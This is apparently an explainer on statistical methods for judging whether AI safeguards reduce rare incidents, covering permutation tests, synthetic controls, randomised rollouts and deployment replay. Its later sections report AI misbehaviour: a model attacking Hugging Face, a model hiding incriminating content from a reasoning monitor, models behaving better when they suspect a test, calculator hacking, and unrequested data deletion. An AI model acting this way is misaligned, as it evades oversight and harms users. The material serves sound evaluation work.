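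The method assumes that adoption dates are unrelated to the outcomes after accounting for the measured characteristics. A team that adopts a safeguard because it is about to fix a serious bug violates this assumption. The method also needs enough adoptions to estimate β, and no two units may adopt at the same time, so it can't be used for a company-wide launch. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) adapts tests for a small number of treated units to varied adoption dates. A developer who draws the dates at random doesn't have to estimate the probabilities.

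Shaikh and Toulis also describe an alternative by Sergio Firpo and Vitor Possebom, which measures how unequal the probabilities of receiving the safeguard would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose one of 40 regions received a safeguard and then had the largest fall in incidents. If every region was equally likely to be chosen, the p-value is 1/40, or 0.025. If that region was k times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, the p-value is k/(k + 39), so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level once k exceeds about 2.05.

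### Synthetic controls

A simple average of other products may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the safeguard. A synthetic control is a weighted average, with weights chosen so that it follows the treated unit as closely as possible. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, combine it with relabelling over time:

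1. Assume the null hypothesis, so that the later counts are what they would have been without the safeguard.
2. Using all the weeks, choose weights for the untouched units. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
3. Subtract the weighted average from the treated unit's count in each week. What remains is the residual.
4. Relabel the residuals, either freely or by circular shifts, and compare the real later weeks with the relabelled ones.

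With equal weights and a constant gap between the products, the residuals in the example are the differences in the table minus their average. Subtracting the average doesn't change how the relabellings rank, so the analyst can relabel the differences directly. The differences in the last four weeks add up to −1. Of the 495 free relabellings, 160 have a sum at least that low, so the p-value is 0.32. Four of the 12 circular shifts have a sum at least that low, which gives a p-value of 0.33. The safeguard's result is unremarkable after removing the shared fall.

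The residuals have to be exchangeable, but the counts no longer do. Trends and shocks don't invalidate the test if the untouched units share them. If the residuals are exchangeable, the p-value is valid even when the model behind the weights is wrong. If the remaining shocks are only stationary, with dependence that fades over time, the p-value from circular shifts is approximately valid, provided the record is long and the estimated weights predict accurately.

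The first step includes the later weeks because weights chosen from the earlier weeks alone fit those weeks too well, which makes the later residuals look large by comparison even if nothing has changed. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues with 50 untouched units, the false alarm rate was closer to its intended level with 19 earlier periods and the null hypothesis imposed than with 99 earlier periods and weights based on those alone.

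Two of the assumptions are doubtful for rare incidents. One is that the safeguard doesn't change the random variation, for example by altering how incidents cluster. The other is that the residuals vary equally before and after the change. If a new model halves the incident rate in every product, the counts usually vary less afterwards, so the residuals aren't exchangeable even if the weighted average follows the fall perfectly.

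### Repeated looks at the data

All these tests assume that the developer analyses the data once, on a date fixed in advance. In practice, someone will probably check every week and be tempted to announce success the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. In van Meer and Koning's simulation (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025), this raised the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 20%. They propose a test that stays valid however often the developer checks.

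The test ranks each new week among all the weeks so far by its number of incidents, and can break ties at random. If the weeks are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and the earlier ranks don't help predict the next one. The developer can then place a fair bet on each rank. For example, a stake of 1 might double when the new week is in the lowest third of the ranks and halve otherwise, with borderline cases settled at random. If the safeguard did nothing, the expected stake stays at 1, since (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1.

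A series of fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 (Ville's inequality). The p-value is therefore 1 divided by the current stake, and the developer can check it every week.

In the twelve-week example, week 9 has no incidents and is certainly in the lowest third, so the stake rises to 2. Week 10 has one incident, which most likely brings the stake back to 1. Weeks 11 and 12 have none and will probably each double it. If so, the final stake is 4 and the p-value is 0.25, compared with 0.091 for a single test at the end. With this bet, even if all four weeks were in the lowest third, the p-value would still be 1/16, or 0.063.

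A bolder bet could triple the stake after a week ranked in the lowest third and lose everything after any other week. Three good weeks would be enough, but one bad week would end the test permanently. Van Meer and Koning avoid such bets by maximising the expected growth of the stake's logarithm. This requires a guess about the size of the effect. The developer can average over several guesses or estimate the effect from the ranks as they arrive, which is slower.

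The guarantee holds only if the developer decides when to stop based on the ranks alone. It doesn't cover ending the test early because of a particularly severe incident, since that decision uses information the ranks don't contain.

The test can also use residuals from a synthetic control. For these residuals, van Meer and Koning solve the problem of overfitted weeks differently from Chernozhukov and colleagues. They divide the weeks before the change into training weeks, which they use to choose the weights, and "blank" weeks, which they don't. They then rank the later weeks only against the blank weeks and each other. Because the weights were fitted to neither the blank weeks nor the later ones, the two groups are more likely to be exchangeable if the safeguard did nothing. However, this method leaves fewer weeks to compare. If the developer trains on four of the eight earlier weeks, week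 9 can be ranked against only four others.

Serial dependence can still cause false alarms. Van Meer and Koning reduce the dependence by averaging neighbouring periods into blocks. But in their simulations with strong dependence and a short history, the false alarm rate reached 9% for one version of the test and 13% for another.

The test does not protect against shared shocks that the comparison units don't remove. It detects any departure from exchangeability, so a model release that cuts incidents will raise the stake just as a working safeguard would. Continuous monitoring can make this worse, because the longer the test runs, the more likely it is to include another release.

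### Placebo dates

Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend always checking the assumptions by running the test on a date when nothing happened, much as the Uruguay study did to choose its window. In the twelve-week example, the analyst could pretend that the safeguard arrived in week 5 and use only weeks 1 to 8. Weeks 1 to 4 had six incidents and weeks 5 to 8 had four. In 27 of the 70 relabellings, the four weeks labelled as after the safeguard have four or fewer incidents in total, so the p-value is 0.39 and there is no sign of a trend.

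This is weak reassurance, because a test with only ten incidents would usually miss even a halving of the rate.

More data would help to detect a trend, but not a shock that coincides with the safeguard. The placebo test uses only weeks 1 to 8, before the safeguard, so a new model arriving in week 9 would not change its p-value. Passing the test on a hundred earlier dates would show that large falls are unusual, but not what caused the fall in week 9.

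Testing the untouched products on the real date is more informative. In the example, these products had 20 incidents before week 9 and 4 after, and the conditional test gives a p-value of 0.059 for this fall. The safeguard can't have directly caused the fall, so the developer has reason to look for a shared shock. The test would still miss a shock that affected only the treated service.

### How large a shock would explain the fall?

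If there is no good comparison unit, the analyst can't estimate the shared shock, but can calculate how large it would have to be. Let κ be the factor by which all shared shocks together changed the recorded incident rate, including changes in detection. In the earlier notation, κ = (S₁/S₀) × (D₁/D₀). The recorded rate ratio is then θκ, so the estimate of θ is the recorded ratio divided by κ. The conditional test needs only one change. If the safeguard did nothing, the probability that an incident falls in the later period is

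q = κt₁ / (κt₁ + t₀)

The table applies this to the twelve-week example and to the main comparison of Waymo's violations in Austin (19 before the fix was complete and six after):

| Fall caused by shared shocks | Waymo: estimate of θ | Waymo: p-value | Twelve weeks: estimate of θ | Twelve weeks: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
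| 20% | 0.39 | 0.029 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 28% | 0.44 | 0.051 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Shared shocks would have to cut violations by 68% to account for Waymo's whole fall, but a 28% cut is enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. The 28% figure is more useful to report because it shows how robust the evidence is to shared shocks. It assumes that violations are independent. In the least favourable case of clustering considered earlier, relabelling weeks already gave a p-value of 0.05, so hardly any shock would be needed to push it above that threshold.

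Whether a 28% drop is large depends on what else was changing. For Waymo, a 28% drop in the number of school buses its cars met would be enough to account for the result's statistical significance. For an AI service, past model releases are a benchmark. Five of the 27 changes in ChatGPT's rates of disallowed content were falls of at least a third. So if a safeguard launched in the same week as a new model and had a result as strong as Waymo's, a fairly ordinary release could account for its statistical significance.

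Sometimes the developer can put an upper limit on how large the shock could have been. It can then report the largest p-value across the plausible shock sizes, as Picchetti does for the unknown persistence of cloud cover. If shared shocks cut Waymo's violations by at most 20%, the largest p-value is 0.029. If the limit is an estimate, Picchetti adds the probability that it is wrong to the p-value. A 20% limit that holds with 99% confidence would give a p-value of 0.029 + 0.01 = 0.039.

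## How can a rollout be designed so that the test is valid?

A developer who hasn't launched a safeguard yet can decide at random who gets it. The p-value then depends on that known random assignment instead of an assumption that the weeks before and after launch are comparable. In the simplest design, a random share of accounts gets the safeguard and the rest serve as a concurrent control.

### Why shared shocks cancel

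Let q now be the share of exposure that has the safeguard. In the earlier notation, the expected counts in week t are

with the safeguard: q × Eₜ × λ × Sₜ × Dₜ × θ

without it: (1 − q) × Eₜ × λ × Sₜ × Dₜ

If incidents are independent, the probability that any one of them comes from the group with the safeguard is the first line divided by the sum of the two. Exposure, the baseline rate, the shock and detection appear in both lines, so they cancel:

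P(incident is in the safeguard group) = qθ / (qθ + 1 − q)

This probability is the same every week, even in a week with a new model, a surge of attackers or a faulty detector, so the analyst can add up the incidents from all the weeks and apply the conditional test to the totals. Under the null hypothesis, θ is 1 and the probability is q. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however many incidents there are, even if a new model arrives on the same day as the safeguard.

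The test is valid even if the release affects the two groups by different factors, because if the safeguard does nothing, the groups differ only through random assignment. Unequal factors do matter for estimating θ. If the new model makes the safeguard redundant, for example, the estimate is an average over the old model and the new one.

The detection rate cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same in both groups. A safeguard that teaches a model to stop stating its intentions lowers detection only in the group that has the safeguard, and randomisation can't correct for that.

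Splitting exposure evenly between the safeguard and control groups lets the test work with few incidents. As in a before-and-after comparison, five are enough if they all occur in the control group. If only 10% of exposure has the safeguard, the test needs at least 29 incidents, and if only 1% does, it needs at least 299. With eleven incidents and an even split, the test has a 73% chance of detecting an 80% fall in the incident rate, compared with 35% for the before-and-after comparison in the twelve-week example.

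### Relabelling by account

The developer should normally randomise accounts rather than conversations. If each conversation were randomised separately, a user whose attempt failed could start another conversation and might get the version without the safety change.

The test must then relabel accounts too. Suppose ten incidents come from five accounts, one with six incidents and four with one each. The control group contains the six-incident account and three of the others, so only one incident comes from the safeguard group. Treating the ten incidents as independent gives a p-value of 11/1,024, or 0.011. But the draw assigned accounts, and these five could have been assigned in 32 ways. Five of those ways put at most one incident in the safeguard group, so the correct p-value is 5/32, or 0.16. The analyst can ignore accounts without incidents because they add nothing to the count in either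 group.

Clusters of incidents that spread across accounts are less of a problem, because relabelling accounts still gives a valid p-value. Suppose a new way of tricking the model spreads to fifty accounts in a week. The incidents are related, but the random assignment of labels did not depend on the trick, and under the sharp null each account would have had the same incidents under either label.

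A safeguard may also change how much people use the service. If it annoys users and some leave, incidents per assigned account fall even if incidents per conversation don't. The developer should compare all accounts in their originally assigned groups, including those that left, and also report incidents per conversation.

### Random switching over time

Some safeguards act on something all accounts share, such as the queue of conversations flagged for human review, so the developer can't apply them to only half the accounts. Online shops have similar problems. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) notes that showing users different prices could amount to price discrimination, and that external search engines need a single version of each product page.

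An alternative is a switchback experiment, which switches the safeguard on and off for the whole service at random times. Unlike in a comparison of concurrent groups, shocks that affect all users don't cancel out, but they add noise instead of bias because the random schedule doesn't depend on them.

The developer can reduce noise by pairing adjacent weeks and randomly choosing which week of each pair has the safeguard. A model release between two pairs then affects both weeks of any given pair equally. Twelve weeks make six pairs and 64 possible assignments, so the smallest p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. The test must swap labels only within pairs, to match how the safeguard was assigned.

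#### Carryover

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a ride-hailing platform that compares a fare of $2 a mile with one of $2.20. The platform divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and draws the fare for each block at random. The experiment therefore contains only 20 random assignments, even though it covers 20,000 requests.

The fare in one block can also affect the next, because it changes where drivers are and which trips are still in progress. An AI service might have similar carryover if agents keep notes from earlier runs, or if attackers who encountered the safeguard last week have changed their methods.

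Carryover complicates the null hypothesis. Liu and Zhong test whether each outcome would be the same under the new policy throughout as under the old policy throughout. Their null doesn't specify the outcomes after a recent mixture of the two, so the analyst can't fill in the outcomes for every reshuffling of the blocks. The sharp null is stricter because it also rules out any effect of switching between policies. For example, an agent might make a serious mistake because its permissions change halfway through a task. An ordinary relabelling test could then detect an effect even if a permanent safeguard would make no difference.

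Liu and Zhong's conditional randomisation test avoids the unknown outcomes by using only part of the data:

1. Before the experiment, choose m, the number of periods after which an earlier assignment no longer matters. Group adjacent blocks into sections longer than m periods, and choose the statistic.
2. After the experiment, keep only the sections that had the same treatment throughout.
3. Exclude the first m periods of each section kept, because their outcomes may still reflect what came before.
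4. Relabel each of these sections as a whole, leave every other assignment as it was, and recompute the statistic.
5. Calculate the p-value from the share of relabellings with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

Suppose the platform pairs its blocks into ten sections, carryover lasts 200 requests, and the first six draws are low, low, high, high, low and high. The analyst keeps the first two sections because each had one fare throughout, low in the first and high in the second, and drops the third because it had one block at each fare. From the first two sections, the test uses requests 201 to 2,000 and 2,201 to 4,000. Each relabelling gives all of a section's requests the same fare.

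The p-value is valid in small samples if the platform drew the blocks at random, carryover lasts at most m periods, and future assignments don't affect present outcomes. It doesn't depend on a model of how the outcomes vary. In simulations, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, even with data prone to extreme values, while the ordinary relabelling test sometimes produced too many false alarms.

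#### The price of long carryover

If each section has even odds of receiving the change, a test at the 5% level needs at least five sections. Four sections can be relabelled in only 16 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 6%. The platform in the example keeps each of its ten sections with probability one half, so there is a 38% chance that fewer than five remain, in which case no result could be significant. The platform could avoid this by treating every block as its own section, since a block of 1,000 requests is much longer than the carryover.

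That option is not available when carryover lasts longer than a block. In one of Liu and Zhong's calculations, an experiment has 300 blocks of 1,000 requests and allows for carryover of 5,000 requests. Each section must then combine six blocks, and the chance that all six have the same treatment is one in 32. On average, 1.56 of the 50 sections remain, and there is a 98% chance that fewer than five do.

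Blocks should be longer than the carryover. Suppose a developer has twelve weeks and expects carryover to last a day. Weekly blocks give 12 random assignments and lose one day in seven. Daily blocks give 84 assignments, but the developer has to pair the days, discard about half the pairs and drop the first day of each remaining pair. That leaves about a quarter of the days, which is a heavy loss when incidents are rare.

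#### Testing for carryover and anticipation

Liu and Zhong also provide tests of the assumptions. The carryover test drops the first m periods of every second section and checks whether the remaining outcomes are related to the treatment in the last block before that section. In the fare example, the test uses the outcomes of requests 2,201 to 4,000 and redraws the fare for requests 1,001 to 2,000. If carryover ends within 200 requests, the earlier fare should not affect those outcomes.

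An analyst can try increasing values of m and stop at the first one the test doesn't reject. The chance of wrongly rejecting any value that was long enough is then at most 5%. The rejections show that carryover lasts longer than the largest rejected value, but the value at which the analyst stops is not an estimate of its length, because the test may have missed the remaining carryover, especially if it appears only after a long delay. If the analyst chooses m from the same outcomes used to test the effect, the false alarm rate of the effect test is not guaranteed to stay within 5%, although it stayed near 5% when Liu and Zhong simulated this.

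Anticipation occurs when people respond to a treatment before it arrives. A rider might decline a trip after hearing that fares will fall, and an attacker who knows that a filter will be off next week might wait. To test for anticipation, the analyst holds the assignments fixed up to a chosen block, redraws the later ones, and checks whether the outcome in that block is related to the later assignments.

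A developer with a dozen incidents would learn almost nothing from either test. It then has to choose m based on knowledge of how the system works, and its best protection against anticipation is to keep the schedule secret.

#### Switching several regions

A service with several regions can switch each one separately, so that regions without the change serve as concurrent controls for those with it. Missault and colleagues recommend balancing such designs so that the same share of units has the treatment at every step and every unit has it equally often. In their simulations and shopping data, this gave more precise estimates than unbalanced switching. If units affect one another, as competing products do, the experimenter can group them and assign whole groups.

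Regions often differ greatly in size. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Paris region, which is so much larger than France's other regions that whichever group contains it may dominate the comparison. The paper's design draws an assignment for each period, checks whether the two groups are similar on chosen measures such as the previous period's outcomes, and redraws if they aren't. The randomisation test has to apply the same acceptance rule to its relabellings. For rare incidents, traffic is probably a better measure to balance than the previous period's incident count, which will be zero in most regions.

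### Rollouts in random order

Many rollouts are gradual because engineers want to catch faults before everyone has the new version. Randomising the order in which groups receive it turns such a rollout into an experiment, as the Melbourne hospital trial did with its wards.

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to four regions one at a time, and the random order is B, D, A, C. The table shows the incidents in the three stages when some regions have the safeguard and others don't, with the counts under the safeguard in bold:

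| Region | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| B | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | **0** | **0** |

Only one of the nine incidents happened under the safeguard. The four regions could have received the safeguard in 24 different orders, and under the sharp null the incident counts would have been the same whatever the order. Every other order puts at least two incidents under the safeguard, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. A model release during stage 2 would not invalidate the test, because the release would have happened at that time under any order. Three regions would not be enough, because with only six possible orders the p-value could not be lower than 1/6.

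Randomising by account allows a much finer division than randomising by region. The developer can give each account a random number from 0 to 100 and turn on the safeguard for accounts whose number is below the current rollout percentage. The share q then changes from week to week, so simply adding up the weeks lets shared shocks affect the comparison again.

Suppose 10% of accounts have a useless safeguard in week 1 and 50% have it in week 2, with a million conversations each week. At the start of week 2, a new model cuts the incident rate from ten per million to two. On average, the safeguard group has two incidents in 600,000 conversations and the control group has ten in 1.4 million. The estimated rate ratio is 0.47, because most of the safeguard group's conversations came after the model improved.

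The remedy is to base each incident's probability of being in the safeguard group on the share of accounts protected that week. Under the null hypothesis, this probability is 10% for an incident in week 1 and 50% for one in week 2. The early stages of a rollout are less informative because most incidents would be in the control group even if the safeguard had no effect. If three incidents occur at each of three stages, with 10%, 25% and 50% of accounts protected, and all nine are in the control group, the p-value is 0.9³ × 0.75³ × 0.5³, or 0.038. With an even split from the start, five incidents, all in the control group, would give a p-value of 0.5⁵, or 0.031.

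Austin's cameras recorded five violations while Waymo was installing its software fix in stages. Suppose Waymo had chosen at random the order in which cars received the fix, and half of Austin's cars had it when each violation occurred. If five different cars without the fix had committed the violations, the test would have given a p-value of 0.031 within two weeks, without comparing November with January.

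### Withholding a safeguard

The main objection to all these designs is that some people go without protection. The harm can be estimated in advance. Suppose a service has 1.25 serious incidents a week and a new safeguard would prevent 80% of them. Withholding it from half the accounts for eight weeks would lead to about five serious incidents in that group instead of one, so about four would happen that the safeguard would have prevented. The experiment would also have only a 31% chance of producing a significant result. That is hard to justify, particularly if the incidents harm people who never agreed to take part.

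A smaller control group can reduce the number of avoidable incidents during the test. Under the usual large-sample approximation, and with the same 80% reduction in the incident rate, a control group of 10% needs about 30% more time than one of 50% to estimate the rate ratio equally well. Even over that longer test, the smaller group would have only about a quarter as many avoidable incidents. The advantage is smaller for weaker safeguards. If the safeguard halved the rate, the test with a 10% control group would take about twice as long as the test with a 50% group.

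The objection also assumes that the safeguard works, but developers run the test because they don't know whether it does. A safeguard can do harm too, for example by blocking legitimate medical questions. If there is real doubt about whether the benefits outweigh such harms, neither group is clearly worse off at the start.

The case for randomisation is strongest when the rollout has to be gradual, because some accounts must wait anyway and a random order leaves no more of them waiting than any other order at the same speed. However, a random order may leave the most dangerous accounts waiting. If a developer knows which accounts those are, it should probably apply the change to them first and randomise the rest, although most of the incidents may then fall outside the experiment.

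#### Attackers who change sides

Attackers blocked by the safeguard may move to unprotected accounts. Suppose each half of a service would have 20 incidents without a safeguard. The safeguard blocks ten in its half, and the blocked attackers open new accounts and succeed in the other half. The protected half then has 10 incidents and the other has 30, so the estimated rate ratio is one third. If every account had the safeguard, attackers could not get around it by switching accounts within the service, and the true ratio would be one half. The experiment would also have prevented no incidents while it ran, because the total would still be 40.

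If the safeguard changes nothing, attackers have no reason to move to unprotected accounts, so the p-value remains valid for the sharp null. But a small p-value could mean only that the safeguard displaced attacks. Assigning whole organisations or regions makes moving harder but leaves fewer possible random assignments. Displacement is less of a problem for accidental failures, because an agent that deletes files by mistake isn't trying to avoid the safeguard.

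#### Hazards that can't wait

If a hazard is severe enough, the developer should deploy the safeguard everywhere at once and accept weaker evidence about its effect, because it would be indefensible to run a randomised test that waits for five catastrophes in the control group. OpenAI did not leave a control group after its model attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused workloads that did not comply with its new safeguards for Astra until it could bring them into compliance.

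### Replaying the same conversations

A developer can sometimes compare two versions without exposing anyone to the worse one. The developer takes real past conversations, removes the system's last reply from each, and has both versions write a new one. Both versions reply to the same conversations, so changes in traffic can't explain a difference between the versions.

This is the basis of the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues tested on ChatGPT. They replayed conversations from one model's deployment with its successor, used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release:

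| Test | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes in disallowed content | 12 correct | 7 correct, using challenging prompts |
| Direction of all 27 changes in disallowed content | 20 correct | 16 correct, using challenging prompts |
| GPT-5.4's rates in nine categories of disallowed content | Better in 6 | Better in 3, using challenging prompts |
| GPT-5.4's rates in all 20 categories | Better in 11 | Better in 9, using the previous model's rate |

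The challenging prompts are conversations that caused earlier models to misbehave. Predictions based on them included six errors on large changes, meaning changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of those errors concerned extremism, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the prediction was no change.

In the last row, simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change, and the researchers found no support for their main hypothesis that it would do better (p = 0.66). Simulation was more useful in the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, beating that assumption in eight of them.

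OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were far larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service. Running both versions in the same faulty environment cancels some of the error in the comparison, but a behaviour that the environment suppresses may not appear in either version.

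#### A paired test

OpenAI used the method to compare two models as coding agents. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at that level and Astra 34 times, which is 53% fewer. It flagged neither model at level 4.

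The natural test swaps the two models' labels within each task, as Fisher's reanalysis did with Darwin's pairs of plants. Tasks where both models or neither produced a flag don't affect the result. If no task produced a flag for both models, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0001, and any such tasks would make it smaller. Similar tasks don't have to be independent. If the models behave alike, their two responses to a task are random draws from the same distribution, so each response is equally likely to have come from either model.

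The p-value doesn't show that Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was slightly less than half its rate for Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. The fall in flags is still some evidence of improvement, since Astra also did better in several tests of its actions.

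Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected one in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Excluding tasks where either model showed this suspicion changed the result little, and Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. However, a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The problem was much smaller in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A detector classified 5.4% of GPT-5.2's real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, while it classified nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations that way.

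Agents pose a further difficulty because the files and websites they acted on have since changed, and an untested model acting on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the original files. When a judge was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time for Astra. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would do so 50% of the time.

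#### Rare incidents in a replay

Replay works poorly for the rarest incidents. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1.25 incidents per million conversations, replaying 54,218 conversations with the old version would produce at least one incident about 7% of the time. If the safeguard prevents 80% of incidents, the developer would need to replay about ten million conversations with both versions to collect 15 incidents in total.

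Replaying only the conversations that led to incidents takes far less compute, but it introduces regression to the mean. These conversations were chosen because the old version failed in them, and it might fail in only a third if it ran again. A useless safeguard would then seem to prevent two thirds of the incidents. The developer must therefore rerun the old version as well and compare the new responses from both versions. Even then, the result applies only to situations like the selected ones.

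Replay also omits what users do next. Williams and colleagues regenerated only a single response, but in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. The omission could matter more for a safeguard against attackers, because a blocked attacker usually tries again.

### What to fix in advance

Randomisation protects the test only if the developer can't adjust the analysis to suit the result. The plan should specify the incident definition, the assignment method, the start and end dates, the statistic and the allowed relabellings, plus m and the sections for a switchback experiment. A model release during the experiment needs no special treatment if the groups are concurrent, but the plan should cover what happens if engineers have to turn off the safeguard.

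The people who rate severity shouldn't know which group an incident came from. Suppose there are six possible incidents, five in the control group and a borderline one in the safeguard group. The p-value is 7/64, or 0.11, if the rater counts the borderline case as serious, and 0.031 if not. A rater who hopes the safeguard works could bias the result without meaning to. Removing group labels from the records may not be enough, because a filter can leave a recognisable refusal message. The developer can remove such messages too, or have raters judge only the harm that followed.

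The stopping rule can be a date or a total number of incidents. Stopping at the fifteenth incident, for example, keeps the conditional test valid because the rule doesn't depend on how the incidents split between the groups. Stopping when the split looks favourable makes the test invalid, unless the developer uses one designed for repeated looks at the data. The developer should also specify in the plan which event would end the experiment early for safety reasons, and how they will analyse the data collected up to that point.

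When Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, for example, they registered their categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests in March 2026, along with a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

They then found two mistakes that had favoured their method. One had made the forecasts from challenging prompts too weak, and correcting it raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. The other was a copying error that gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. Because the plan was public, the researchers could report the results before and after the corrections, and they no longer describe the 0.047 result as confirmatory.
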